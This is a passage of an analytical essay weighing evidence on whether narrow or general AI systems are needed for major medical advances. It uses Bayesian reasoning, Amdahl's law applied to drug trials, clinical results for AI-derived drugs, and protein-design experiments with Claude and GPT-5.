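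Mayo also warns against relying on likelihood ratios alone. A single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so it gives an infinite ratio in favour of the rival claim that 90% of swans are white. But the true figure could be 30% or 60%. The same mistake is possible here, since the three views don't cover every possibility and perhaps none of them holds for half of the major benefits. *Bayes’ rule odds form* shows that the relative odds among named candidates stay correct however much probability the unnamed ones have. So the 0.77 in the second example is general necessity's share of the three views' combined probability.

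Mayo's other objection is that a likelihood ratio calculated from a successful result alone ignores how people came to select that result. Suppose companies try a hundred drug designs from narrow systems and publicise one that works. Suppose also that each design has a 6% chance of success if narrow sufficiency is true and a 3% chance if it is false. If researchers had picked a single design in advance and it had worked, the ratio would be 2. But the chance that at least one design in a hundred works is 99.8% if narrow sufficiency is true and 95.2% if it is false, so the ratio is only about 1.05. Bayesians can avoid the error in this case by describing the observation fully, as "at least one success in a hundred attempts", but only if companies publish the number of attempts.

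### How investment distorts the count

Simply counting the discoveries that narrow and general AI have each produced would be a poor comparison, because the two do not receive the same funding. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, announced that it had raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to GEN's *Pharma races to scale AI as billions flow into drug discovery*. That is a very large sum for specialised AI, but Javorsky's figure for private spending on building superintelligence in 2026 is over 250 times as large. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because one is a single company's funding round and the other is a whole industry's spending for a year, much of which has nothing to do with science.

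Some researchers, like the money, have moved towards general AI. Constantin (2026) reported in June, in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, that Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, was joining Anthropic, which builds general models. He had already moved from frontier science to AI coding tools at Google, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. He has not said what he will do at Anthropic, so he may return to biology there.

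Suppose general systems receive $90 billion and produce 30 important discoveries, while narrow systems receive $10 billion and produce 10. General systems produce three times as many discoveries, but at $3 billion each, compared with $1 billion each for narrow systems. When funding is this uneven, a lead for general systems in the raw count is probable under all three views, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

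Dividing by cost doesn't fully solve the problem. Specialists may have started with the easiest problems, which, like protein folding, had plenty of data and a clear measure of success. Another $80 billion for narrow systems might then buy far fewer than 80 discoveries. The estimate of TN, the arrival date if only narrow systems improve, depends on what the next narrow project would achieve, and the average of past projects can be a poor guide to that.

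### Why failures expire sooner than successes

Later models can usually repeat a general model's useful scientific work, but a failure applies only to the model tested, with the tools it had, and a stronger model may be released within months. More failures than successes therefore go out of date, so a tally of results that still hold will contain too many successes, even if researchers originally published equal numbers of both. Citing old failures as if they described current systems is the opposite mistake.

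Published research often describes models that developers have already replaced. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) audited 40 studies and found that the newest model in each was typically 281 days old when the study appeared. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so the figure may not hold for the whole field. Only three of the studies had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model. He expects claims about what AI can or cannot do to age fastest, and findings about people and institutions to last longer. If he is right, evidence for the other-limits view will often outlast evidence about the abilities of general systems.

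*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined a much larger set of papers and scored the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, a wider gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers don't say when they ran their tests, so many of the dates are estimates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the gap was 3.52 points. About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

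A randomised trial is usually the best way to find out whether a system helps, but *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that randomised trials tested models about 14 months older than those in other kinds of empirical study. By the time a negative result appears, a defender of general systems can reasonably answer that the model is obsolete.

The explanation that a model was "not yet strong enough" becomes much weaker if three generations in a row fail the same test. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat the old tests, and they caution that a newer model might fail as well. When a newer model replaces one that failed, the fair response is to run the same test on the new one.

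### A crux that both sides share

A crux is a factual question whose answer would change what a party to a dispute believes about the main question. Duncan Sabien's *Double Crux* describes a method for finding one that works for both parties. He wrote it for the handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. The two people first define their disagreement in terms of specific cases. Each then lists the beliefs that support their own conclusion, and they compare lists to find a statement on which they disagree and which could change either person's mind. Before accepting it, both imagine that the answer has gone against them and ask whether they would change their mind. If not, they keep searching.

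In Sabien's example, two people argue about school uniforms. They have made progress once both accept that schools should have uniforms if and only if uniforms prevent bullying. They can then find out whether uniforms do prevent it. Sabien admits that nobody has formally studied whether the method works. One reader of the handbook objected that people who know too little about a subject can waste time searching their own opinions for a crux, and would do better to consult specialists.

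In terms of Bayes' rule, people who share a crux agree on the likelihoods even though they start from different probabilities. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, accept the likelihoods in the second example. Ana gives narrow sufficiency a probability of 0.7, general necessity 0.2 and other limits 0.1, while Ben gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If general agents double the yield, Ana's probability for general necessity rises from 0.2 to 0.57, so the experiment is a crux for her. If general agents don't double the yield, Ben's probability for general necessity falls only from 0.7 to 0.56, because he can still say that the models were too weak.

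The experiment becomes a double crux if Ben commits himself further. Suppose he names a future generation of models and says that, if general necessity is true, agents built on those models have a 0.9 chance of doubling the yield. A negative result would then lower his probability of general necessity from 0.7 to 0.2. By making this commitment, Ben does what Popper asked and gives up the excuse that made his view hard to test.

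Amodei and Javorsky disagree over whether more intelligence can get around the slowness of biology, and they may already have a candidate for a double crux. If an AI system invented a method that regulators would accept in place of a slow animal study, that would cast serious doubt on one of Javorsky's main premises. If much stronger systems spent years on the problem and produced nothing that regulators would accept, that would cast serious doubt on one of Amodei's.

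## Whether intelligence is what limits medicine

Amodei and Javorsky disagree about whether a more capable AI could get past the obstacles to new medicines. The clinical record is still limited, but enough drugs designed with AI have now gone through trials to offer some evidence.

### The obstacles, from the laboratory to the market

The first argument that intelligence is not the limit is that medicine often lacks the right data. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that were already in a standard format, and biologists knew how to check whether a predicted shape was right. Transformer points out that no comparable archive exists for cancer. Cancer includes more than 200 diseases, and a treatment could be anything from a small molecule to a living cell. A biopsy shows part of a tumour at one moment. Measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so nobody can follow the same cells as they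 become resistant to a drug.

Old records don't supply the missing data. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist quoted in Transformer, grants that his field has "piles and piles of data" but says that nobody knows how to clean and categorise it, or whether that is possible. Researchers probably never recorded some of the variables that matter. *Levers for Biological Progress*, Asimov Press' reply to Amodei, argues that biology has too few high-quality datasets for anyone to use a superintelligence to its full potential there today.

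Javorsky also doubts that computers could calculate what nobody has measured. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, she argues that graphics processors covering the whole Earth could not simulate even a minute of one person's biology. This argument is weaker than the one about missing data, because full simulation may not be necessary. AlphaFold predicts protein structures without simulating the physics of folding, and a model of disease might find similar shortcuts if it had the measurements.

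Biological data take time to collect because cells have to divide and mice have to breed. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that nobody will find a practical way to scale up measurements of how long a primate lives. Robots could run more experiments side by side, but each would take as long as before. Kimmel adds that today's robots struggle with laboratory work because it requires constant small adjustments based on faint signals. He thinks superintelligence and better hardware could change that, so intelligence might eventually help overcome the second of these obstacles.

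A drug that works in the laboratory still has to be tested in people. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, stresses the role of the endpoint, the outcome that a trial measures. If the endpoint is complete remission for at least five years, investigators have to wait five years, even if the drug is perfect. Raising the odds that a drug works therefore doesn't shorten the trial needed to prove it.

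Money and politics can stop a drug at any stage. Javorsky gives the example of halicin, the unprofitable antibiotic. BioSpace's *ASCO* (2026) gives a more recent one. In August 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled more than 20 government contracts for vaccines based on messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making proteins. Better AI would not have prevented the cancellations, which included contracts with Moderna. The company dropped three vaccine candidates that November.

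Javorsky also appeals to history. When her father had cancer of the oesophagus, about 20% of patients survived for five years. Fourteen years later, she found a figure of 21.9%, although medical knowledge had grown enormously. But medical knowledge can grow without researchers becoming more intelligent, and Amodei's claim is about the rare skill of the few people who make major discoveries. Progress might also have slowed further without the extra knowledge, if scientists had already found the easier treatments. The history does show that more research doesn't automatically produce more cures, but it is much weaker evidence about what a very capable AI could do.

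### What Amdahl's law allows

The arithmetic behind this argument comes from computing. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a program brings limited gains, because the rest of the program still runs at its old speed. In the usual formula, p is the share of the total time that can be accelerated and s is how many times faster that share becomes:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

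Suppose a new drug takes 5 years to discover and 7 years to test and approve. Discovery is then 5/12 of the total.

| Speed of discovery | Discovery (years) | Trials and approval (years) | Total (years) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 5 | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 2.5 | 7 | 9.5 | 1.26 |
| Ten times as fast | 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Instant | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1.71 |

Doubling the speed of discovery saves two and a half years, while going from a tenfold speed-up to instant discovery saves only six months. This is also a problem for the general-necessity view, because if narrow tools could make discovery ten times as fast, a general system could save at most another six months at that stage. And if five years still counts as a short delay, no amount of AI in discovery alone could refute the other-limits view for this drug.

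Seven years is a reasonable figure for the later stages, and perhaps a generous one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei gives 7 to 8 years as the typical time a candidate spends in the regulatory pipeline in the United States or Europe. The American trade association BIO and two data companies, in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), found a longer average of 10.5 years for drugs that won approval:

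| Stage | Main purpose | Average length (years) | Share of candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose in a small group | 2.3 | 52.0% |
| Phase 2 | First evidence that the drug works | 3.6 | 28.9% |
| Phase 3 | Large comparison with a placebo or existing treatment | 3.3 | 57.8% |
| Regulatory review | Decision on approval | 1.3 | 90.6% |

The 5 years for discovery are more questionable, because they suit a drug whose makers already know which protein to target. For Alzheimer's disease, scientists might need another 30 years to understand the cause well enough to choose a target. The total would then be 37 years, and instant understanding would cut it to 7, a more than fivefold speedup. So the result depends on why understanding the cause would take 30 years. Amodei's example of CRISPR, which biologists knew about for decades before anyone saw its use, suggests that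 a cleverer observer could have saved much of the time. Kimmel's example of primates suggests the opposite, because nobody can deduce how long the animals would have lived.

### Whether AI could shorten the trials

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that intelligence will find ways around such limits, including the seven years of trials. He attributes much of the trials' slowness to how poorly the drugs work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so investigators need thousands of patients to find out whether it is worth taking. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which worked very well, in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been possible.

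The statistics of trials support him up to a point. Many cancer trials end once a set number of patients have relapsed or died. They report a hazard ratio, which is the rate of relapse or death in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means that the drug lowers the rate by a fifth. For two equal groups, with the usual 5% limit on false positives and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, a standard formula gives the number of relapses and deaths the trial needs:

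number needed = 42 / (ln HR)²

Here HR is the hazard ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a trial enrols 1,000 patients on one day, and 30% of those not given the drug relapse or die within two years.

| Hazard ratio | Relapses and deaths needed | Approximate time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 844 | Nearly 12 years |
| 0.58 | 142 | 13 months |
| 0.3 | 29 | 3 months |

A company would spend more money to enrol several thousand more patients rather than wait 12 years. Still, the table shows that a much better drug can shorten a trial even though the disease progresses no faster. Teslo's objection holds for endpoints with a fixed duration, such as five years of remission. It also holds for late side effects and relapses, since a three-month result can't show what will happen in year four. COVID-19 was an unusually favourable case because the virus spread so fast that infections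 accumulated within weeks.

In his 2026 essay, Amodei asks regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI in place of some slow experiments. He proposes using AI to model how a drug moves through the body, predict toxicity, select doses, check biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) and simulate part of a trial's comparison group. If these uses work, they weaken the view that medicine is limited by something other than intelligence. But most of them are single tasks with their own kind of data, and narrow systems do well at such tasks. Javorsky herself praises models that predict toxicity. If specialised software can do most of this work, trials will become shorter whether or not general AI improves.

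Amodei's last proposal, which Teslo also supports, is to develop better surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for a later outcome such as death. Transformer notes that the idea is partly circular, because the data needed to show that a biomarker predicts survival must come from human trials, which have to run at their present pace for now. Teslo would prefer to run more early human trials and start them sooner, while Amodei wants to reduce what trials require. Her reform would produce some of the data that his plan needs.

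Amodei also replies that researchers could test many drugs in parallel. That is a good answer to Amdahl's law if the drugs don't depend on one another, because a seven-year trial delays the first new drugs but doesn't limit how many arrive together. It fails when scientists must learn from one trial before designing the next drug. Amodei allows for "a few tries" and assumes that each whole try takes about a year. Three tries would then take about three years, well within the 5 to 10 in which he expects a century of progress. At seven years each, they would take 21. His forecast for biology therefore depends on trials becoming several times shorter, and anyone can check whether that is happening.

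### How much better candidates would help

The Amdahl's law calculation above covers only a drug that succeeds, but most candidates fail. Multiplying the four pass rates that BIO reported gives a 7.9% chance that a drug entering phase 1 will reach the market. Companies therefore test about 13 candidates in phase 1 for each approval.

Raising the success rate of drug candidates can save more time than speeding up discovery. If 10% of candidates succeed, an approval takes ten attempts on average, and at 20% it takes five. A company that tested them one after another, at seven years each, would wait an average of 70 years at the lower rate and 35 at the higher one. Real companies test several at once and abandon most failures early, so they save less time than this, and part of the benefit is money. Still, long trials don't prove that something other than intelligence limits medicine, because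 AI could bring a cure forward by decades without shortening any trial if it chose the right drug sooner.

In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) made the first attempt to measure how these drugs perform, counting the molecules that AI-focused biotechnology companies had taken through trials by the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 (88%) succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is close to the historical average. If these rates held and success rates in later stages stayed the same, about 18% of candidates would reach the market.

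Most of that estimate's uncertainty comes from phase 2. The phase 2 sample is only ten molecules, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. If it is 28.9%, the rate BIO found for all drugs, the overall rate falls to 13%. Companies would then still need six or seven phase 2 trials for each approval, as before, and the better phase 1 results would have spared them only phase 1 failures, which are the cheapest.

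Javorsky's account would lead us to expect this difference between the two phases. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and how the body absorbs it, and a model can learn about both from chemists' large libraries of compounds. Phase 2 also tests whether the chosen target matters in the disease, and the data on that are much poorer. Mahajan, in *AI After Drug Development*, likewise looks beyond the search for drug candidates, which is not the bottleneck according to the interview's introduction. He works for Noetik, a startup that develops cancer therapies with AI.

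Specialised tools also have limits in chemistry. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery*, tested Boltz-2, a model that predicts how a molecule fits a protein and how tightly it binds. They ran it on 16,780 compounds for one protein and 21,702 for another. Its scores agreed weakly to moderately with physics-based calculations. Among the 100 most promising compounds, where a chemist most needs guidance, the scores and calculations were not significantly correlated. They concluded that Boltz-2 is useful for fast initial screening but can't reliably pick the best compounds. However, some of the disagreement may come from errors in the calculations, which are not laboratory measurements.

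### What the trials have found so far

No drug that its makers call AI-discovered had reached the market by August 2026, according to Transformer. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Takeda, the Japanese company that owns it, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted its application and aims to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

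Its results are strong. In two phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. A separate trial compared it with Sotyktu, an existing pill from Bristol Myers Squibb. More than 35% of patients taking Takeda's pill had completely clear skin, over two and a half times the rate for Sotyktu (BioSpace, *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*).

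Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-designed is debatable. Nimbus Therapeutics, which developed it, relied heavily on Schrödinger software that calculates from physics how strongly a molecule will bind, and machine learning played a supporting part. Nimbus also didn't need AI to find the target, because Sotyktu blocks the same protein, TYK2, and scientists already had good reason to think that blocking it would work.

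Approval would only slightly favour narrow sufficiency over general necessity, because we would expect a better molecule for a known target under both views. The phase 3 results also make approval likely, so we already have most of that evidence. The timetable gives the other-limits view some support, because the whole process has been long even though doctors can see the result of a psoriasis treatment on the skin within 16 weeks. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update* dates Takeda's purchase of the drug to 2022, more than four years before the planned decision.

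Rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a better test of whether AI can find new biology. Insilico Medicine used one specialised system to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase 2a trial in China in which 71 patients were randomly assigned to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were somewhat more common at the higher doses than on the placebo.

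They also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. That is encouraging because the disease normally gets steadily worse, but only 18 patients took that dose, and the two groups' margins of error overlapped. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether patients live longer. The result is modest evidence for narrow sufficiency, and stronger evidence than another TYK2 drug would be, because the target was new. A larger trial with the same result would be much stronger evidence against the other-limits view, because it would mean software had found a useful target in existing, imperfect data.

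Any count of AI-derived drugs should include the failures. BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293 did not relieve symptoms in a phase 2 trial in 2023. In 2025 Recursion dropped REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. Both results fit the pattern that AI-derived drugs are safe enough to test but no more likely than other drugs to work.

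Isomorphic Labs should eventually provide clearer evidence about specialised AI, because it builds directly on AlphaFold. In January 2025 Hassabis hoped to have its first drugs in trials by the end of that year, but a year later he moved the target to the end of 2026. The delay slightly supports the view that laboratory work sets the pace. The start of a first trial would not favour any of the three views, because a safety study in a few dozen volunteers is likely under all of them.

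### The Moderna–Merck cancer vaccine

Intismeran autogene, a cancer vaccine that Moderna and Merck make separately for each patient, is the largest clinical success with a machine-learning component, though its makers don't usually describe it as AI-designed. According to Europa Press' *Una vacuna personalizada contra el melanoma combinada con inmunoterapia reduce el riesgo* (2026), technicians sequence the patient's tumour and identify abnormal proteins that healthy cells lack. The vaccine contains mRNA instructions for up to 34 of them, so that the immune system learns to attack any cancer cells left after surgery.

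A tumour can have many more mutations than that, and most of them provoke no useful immune response. Predicting which ones will is a narrow job for software, and machine learning suits it. In BioSpace's *ESMO 2026* (2026), Merck's Jane Healy confirmed that AI and machine learning are part of the algorithm, and she also credited genome science and mRNA technology. A general language model can't have produced the basic design, because patients in the phase 2 trial had more than five years of follow-up by June 2026. Their treatment must have begun by mid-2021, over a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

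Moderna and Merck announced in August 2026 that the phase 3 trial had succeeded and published the figures in October. Investigators randomly assigned 1,137 people who had had a melanoma removed to receive either the vaccine or a placebo, alongside Merck's immunotherapy Keytruda. HealthDay's *ESMO* (2026) reports that after two years, 82.2% of the vaccine group were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0% of the placebo group, and the hazard ratio was 0.58. Doctors had to vaccinate about eight patients for one more to be alive without a recurrence at two years. Severe side effects were slightly more common with the vaccine, at 23.6% against 20.3%. The trial has not yet shown that vaccinated patients live longer, and Europa Press reports that the investigators need more follow-up to find out.

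This is good evidence that medicine can make a substantial advance without general AI. It favours narrow sufficiency over general necessity, but only moderately, because we can infer little about most major benefits from one success in melanoma. We don't know how much the software contributed, because the trial compared the vaccine with a placebo, not with a vaccine whose targets were chosen by simpler rules. If the simpler vaccine would have worked nearly as well, most of the benefit came from mRNA and sequencing.

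The history of the vaccine also supports the view that factors other than intelligence limit medicine. The companies asked regulators in 2024 about seeking approval based on phase 2 results, and the FDA discouraged them, according to BioSpace's *Moderna stock nearly doubles as Merck-partnered mRNA cancer vaccine meets Phase 3*. They now expect to launch in 2027, so patients will have waited about three years for a treatment that already existed. Faster discovery would not have shortened that wait. Amodei could reply that regulators should have accepted the earlier evidence, but the phase 2 trial had only 157 patients, and the larger trial showed that its hazard ratio of 0.51 was somewhat too optimistic.

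Financial incentives will affect what happens next. KSL's *Merck/Moderna cancer vaccine cuts melanoma death or recurrence risk by 42%* reports that Moderna's shares closed more than 17% lower on the day the results leaked, after nearly quadrupling since August. Analysts doubted the vaccine would work as well in other cancers. Some also thought giving immunotherapy before surgery might achieve as much for less money.

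### Results that would change the picture most

A much higher success rate in phase 2 would do the most damage to the other-limits view. Suppose companies took 100 AI-derived drugs into phase 2, all aimed at targets that no earlier drug had used, and 60 succeeded. That would be about twice the usual rate, and the difference would be too large to be luck in a sample of that size. Missing data and poor understanding of biology cause many phase 2 failures, so the result would mean that AI had overcome these problems without waiting for better measurements. Defenders of the view could still cite slow trials and bad incentives, but they could no longer claim that AI barely changes when cures arrive.

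The strongest evidence against narrow sufficiency would be a gain that depended on whether a general system chose the drug target. For example, specialised tools might keep producing safe, well-made molecules that fail in phase 2, while drugs for targets chosen by general systems succeed twice as often. The general systems would need to have used the same data and the same molecule-design tools, because otherwise their advantage might come from better measurements or better chemistry.

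The vaccine could provide the strongest evidence against the claim that major benefits require general AI. Moderna and Merck are already testing it in lung, bladder and kidney cancer. These trials are hard tests because melanoma, as one analyst told Reuters, "was supposed to be the best case." If the vaccine reduces deaths in all three cancers, and a comparison shows that its selection software matters, then a narrow system designed before ChatGPT will have helped produce a major benefit across several common cancers.

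## Direct comparisons of specialised and general systems

Laboratory experiments can measure an AI system's contribution faster and more cheaply than clinical trials, because researchers can give several groups the same problem and vary only the help each gets. To compare narrow and general AI, they would need to vary both who directs the work and whether specialised tools are available.

### A two-by-two experiment

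Suppose the task is to design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target protein, as many medicines do. Human scientists direct two groups and a general agent directs two more. Within each pair, one group has specialised protein-design models and the other has none. All four work on the same targets and send the same number of designs to a laboratory that doesn't know where they came from. The hit rate is the share of designs that bind. Here are two invented sets of results:

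| | Humans alone | Humans with tools | Agent alone | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tools do the work | 1% | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| The combination does the work | 1% | 3% | 2% | 20% |

In the top row, the tools add nine percentage points for humans and ten for the agent. When both have the tools, the agent is only two points ahead. Human scientists could find as many binders as the agent by testing a fifth more designs, so this result would support the view that specialised tools are enough for this task.

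In the bottom row, the tools add two percentage points for humans and 18 for the agent. Human scientists would have to test almost seven times as many designs to match the agent, which would favour the view that general AI is necessary. But the agent alone reaches only 2%, so this result would also show that general AI needs narrow tools. A defender of narrow systems could reply that the humans used the tools badly, and that a specialised program could automate the workflow without a language model. It would therefore be worth adding a fifth group that uses such a program. Cradle's *8x improvement in EGFR binding affinity* describes how the company's specialised platform won a contest among 130 teams with a binder about four times as strong as its nearest competitor's.

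With the usual 5% limit on false positives, researchers would need about 3,800 designs per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 12%, but only about 50 per group for the difference between 3% and 20%. A small experiment could therefore reveal a large advantage for the agent, but not a slight one.

Researchers would also have to stop the agent without tools from acquiring them, since an agent with internet access can download a protein-design model. They should record time and cost as well as hits, because the dispute is about delay. An agent that only matches human experts but finishes in a day could still deliver a benefit sooner.

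TN is the arrival date if only narrow systems improve. Today's agents would still be available in that scenario, so the closest test of the delay would compare this year's agent with next year's, first using this year's tools and then using next year's.

### Claude and the protein-design tools

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports a test in which two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, designed protein binders for 16 targets. Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, chose the targets and wrote a prompt of about 16,000 words. The models then had 24 to 48 hours to research the targets, choose where to bind, install and run public design programs, and rank 30 designs for each target. Two outside laboratories tested the designs without knowing which model had produced them. One target gave unusable data. For the other 15 targets,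 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound, including at least one for each of 14 targets.

Specialised models did most of the designing. Some proposed shapes for the new proteins, some chose amino acids that should fold into those shapes, and others predicted whether the finished protein would attach to the target. Claude chose which programs to run, which part of the target to aim at and which designs to keep. About a third of the prompt was scientific guidance, including a scoring method Anthropic had already validated, so Claude also had some of a human expert's knowledge.

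The experiment had no group without specialised tools and no matched group of human experts. Shanehsazzadeh doesn't claim that Claude did better than an expert would with the same tools and budget. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compares the results with a "typical" hit rate of 10–15%, but that is an average across different targets, teams and generations of tools in a public database.

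Contests offer a somewhat better comparison. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories, had already run public competitions on six of the targets.

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Contest entries that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
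| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

The gaps on the first four targets are too large to be chance, but unequal conditions may partly explain them. The entrants included non-experts and had different budgets, while Claude could spend up to $10,000 on computing for a single target. Claude's reading list included results from four of the contests. It also had newer tools than some entrants, since Adaptyv Bio held the first round on EGFR in 2024 and one of Claude's main scoring models came out in 2026.

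The average entrant is also a weak standard for comparison. In *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs*, Kosonocky, Abel and colleagues describe a contest to design binders for immune cells that attack cancer. About 6% of the designs worked, but the teams' hit rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%. A two-by-two experiment could therefore show a large advantage for the agent or none, depending on which of those teams took part.

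The TREM2 contest compared autonomous agents with human designers, who were probably assisted by agents too. The Luma invitation to what appears to be the same event asked the human teams to use agents. *Claude-Enabled Protein Binder Design Shows Progress, but TREM2 Results Need Context*, on thenote.app, reports that 12 of 35 designs from six autonomous agents bound (34%), compared with 25 of 65 from human designers (38%). Those samples are too small to show which side was better.

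Average precision measures how well a ranking puts the real binders near the top. In Anthropic's data, Claude's rankings of the designs scored 0.48, against 0.35 for a random order. Sorting the same designs by the specialised models' predictions scored 0.52, and a set of seven other specialised predictors scored 0.57. A short program that sorted the designs by these predictions would therefore have ranked them at least as well as Claude did. This fits the invented result in which the specialised tools account for Claude's hits, though the comparison covers only the ranking and not Claude's earlier choices.

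Using a more capable general model also raised the hit rate less than providing more resources did. On the same 13 targets with the same budget, Opus 4.8 had a hit rate of 22.6% and the generally stronger Mythos Preview had 26.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, with 2.8 times as much computing per target, its hit rate on those 13 rose to 36.7%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a rate of nearly 50% on 12 targets for a later model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic would have to run both models on the same targets, with the same tools and budget, to show that the better model caused that increase.

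The best sign that the combination matters comes from TNFα, an inflammatory protein for which several earlier design efforts had reported no binders. Twelve of Claude's 150 designs bound to it, but all twelve came from Opus 4.8, the weaker model, and derived from only four basic shapes, so luck may have played a large part.

Claude's clearest contribution was saving labour. Adaptyv Bio recalls that installing one structure-prediction program could take hours, and estimates that work that recently took a laboratory a year now takes a few weeks. Adaptyv Bio sells the tests, so it has an interest in promoting this idea. Even if Claude did save a full year, losing that year would be a short delay for a drug if D is five years. Anthropic itself says that speeding up drug development often depends more on "policy and operational bottlenecks" than on better science.

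### GPT-5 and the missing optimiser

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, used GPT-5, a general model from OpenAI, to improve cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins outside living cells by mixing DNA instructions with the contents of broken-up bacteria and many other ingredients. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next batch. They tested 36,000 mixtures over six months. The cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of a standard test protein, 40% less than the $698 of the best published recipe, and yielded 27% more protein.

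A narrow optimiser could have attempted the same job. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts the yields of untried mixtures and picks the next batch. Smith and colleagues cite several earlier uses of machine learning to improve these reactions, but they describe no control run with a narrow optimiser. They compared GPT-5 only with the published recipe, using the recipe's reported yield rather than one measured at Ginkgo. General AI added very little if an optimiser with the same robots would have reached $430 after 36,000 mixtures, but a great deal if the optimiser would have stopped at $600.

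The conditions also changed halfway through. Staff improved the lysate and switched to a different DNA template. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and the paper containing the record recipe. OpenAI says that GPT-5 then took three rounds to beat the record. Performance jumped after the changes, but nobody can tell how much each one contributed. With the new software, GPT-5 could also have fitted its own statistical models, which makes it harder to separate an agent with tools from an agent without them.

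Part of the saving may have come from Ginkgo's protocol. Lysate and DNA made up over 90% of the published recipe's cost. The protocol normally fixed both at lower levels than the recipe did, and GPT-5 varied the rest. At the published yield, these lower levels alone would cut the cost from $698 to about $560 per gram, roughly half of the total saving. But using less lysate could also have lowered the yield, so some of the saving is still due to GPT-5's mixtures, which raised it.

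GPT-5 proposed more than 20 ingredients that were not on its list, which a standard optimiser can't do, and several ended up in the best recipes. Before it had seen the paper reporting the record, it suggested some of the ingredients that had made that record possible. A good follow-up would run GPT-5 and an optimiser on the original list, then give the optimiser GPT-5's longer list. If the optimiser matched GPT-5 only with the longer list, the general model's contribution would be its chemical knowledge, which a human biochemist might also be able to supply.

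### Why SEE does not test systems like AlphaFold

General models clearly outperform models specialised for science on *Science Edge Evaluation* (SEE; Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. The questions come from published papers and laboratory work. A model has to interpret evidence such as a gel image or an X-ray pattern and draw only the conclusions it supports. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, while the four specialised models averaged 25.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 54.9%.

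The four specialised systems are language models that their developers trained or adapted for science. They answer questions in all three sciences, so they are closer to general systems than to AlphaFold, which could not take the test. The result therefore doesn't show that narrow AI is worse than general AI. SEE is more relevant to Aguirre's suggestion of a model that divides its training between general knowledge and a few specialities.

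Even there, the comparison is weak evidence, because the two groups differ in more than specialisation. All four science models belong to one family, Intern, whose best model scored 29.0%, while the general group includes the newest models from the richest laboratories. To isolate the effect of science training, researchers would have to test the same model before and after it.

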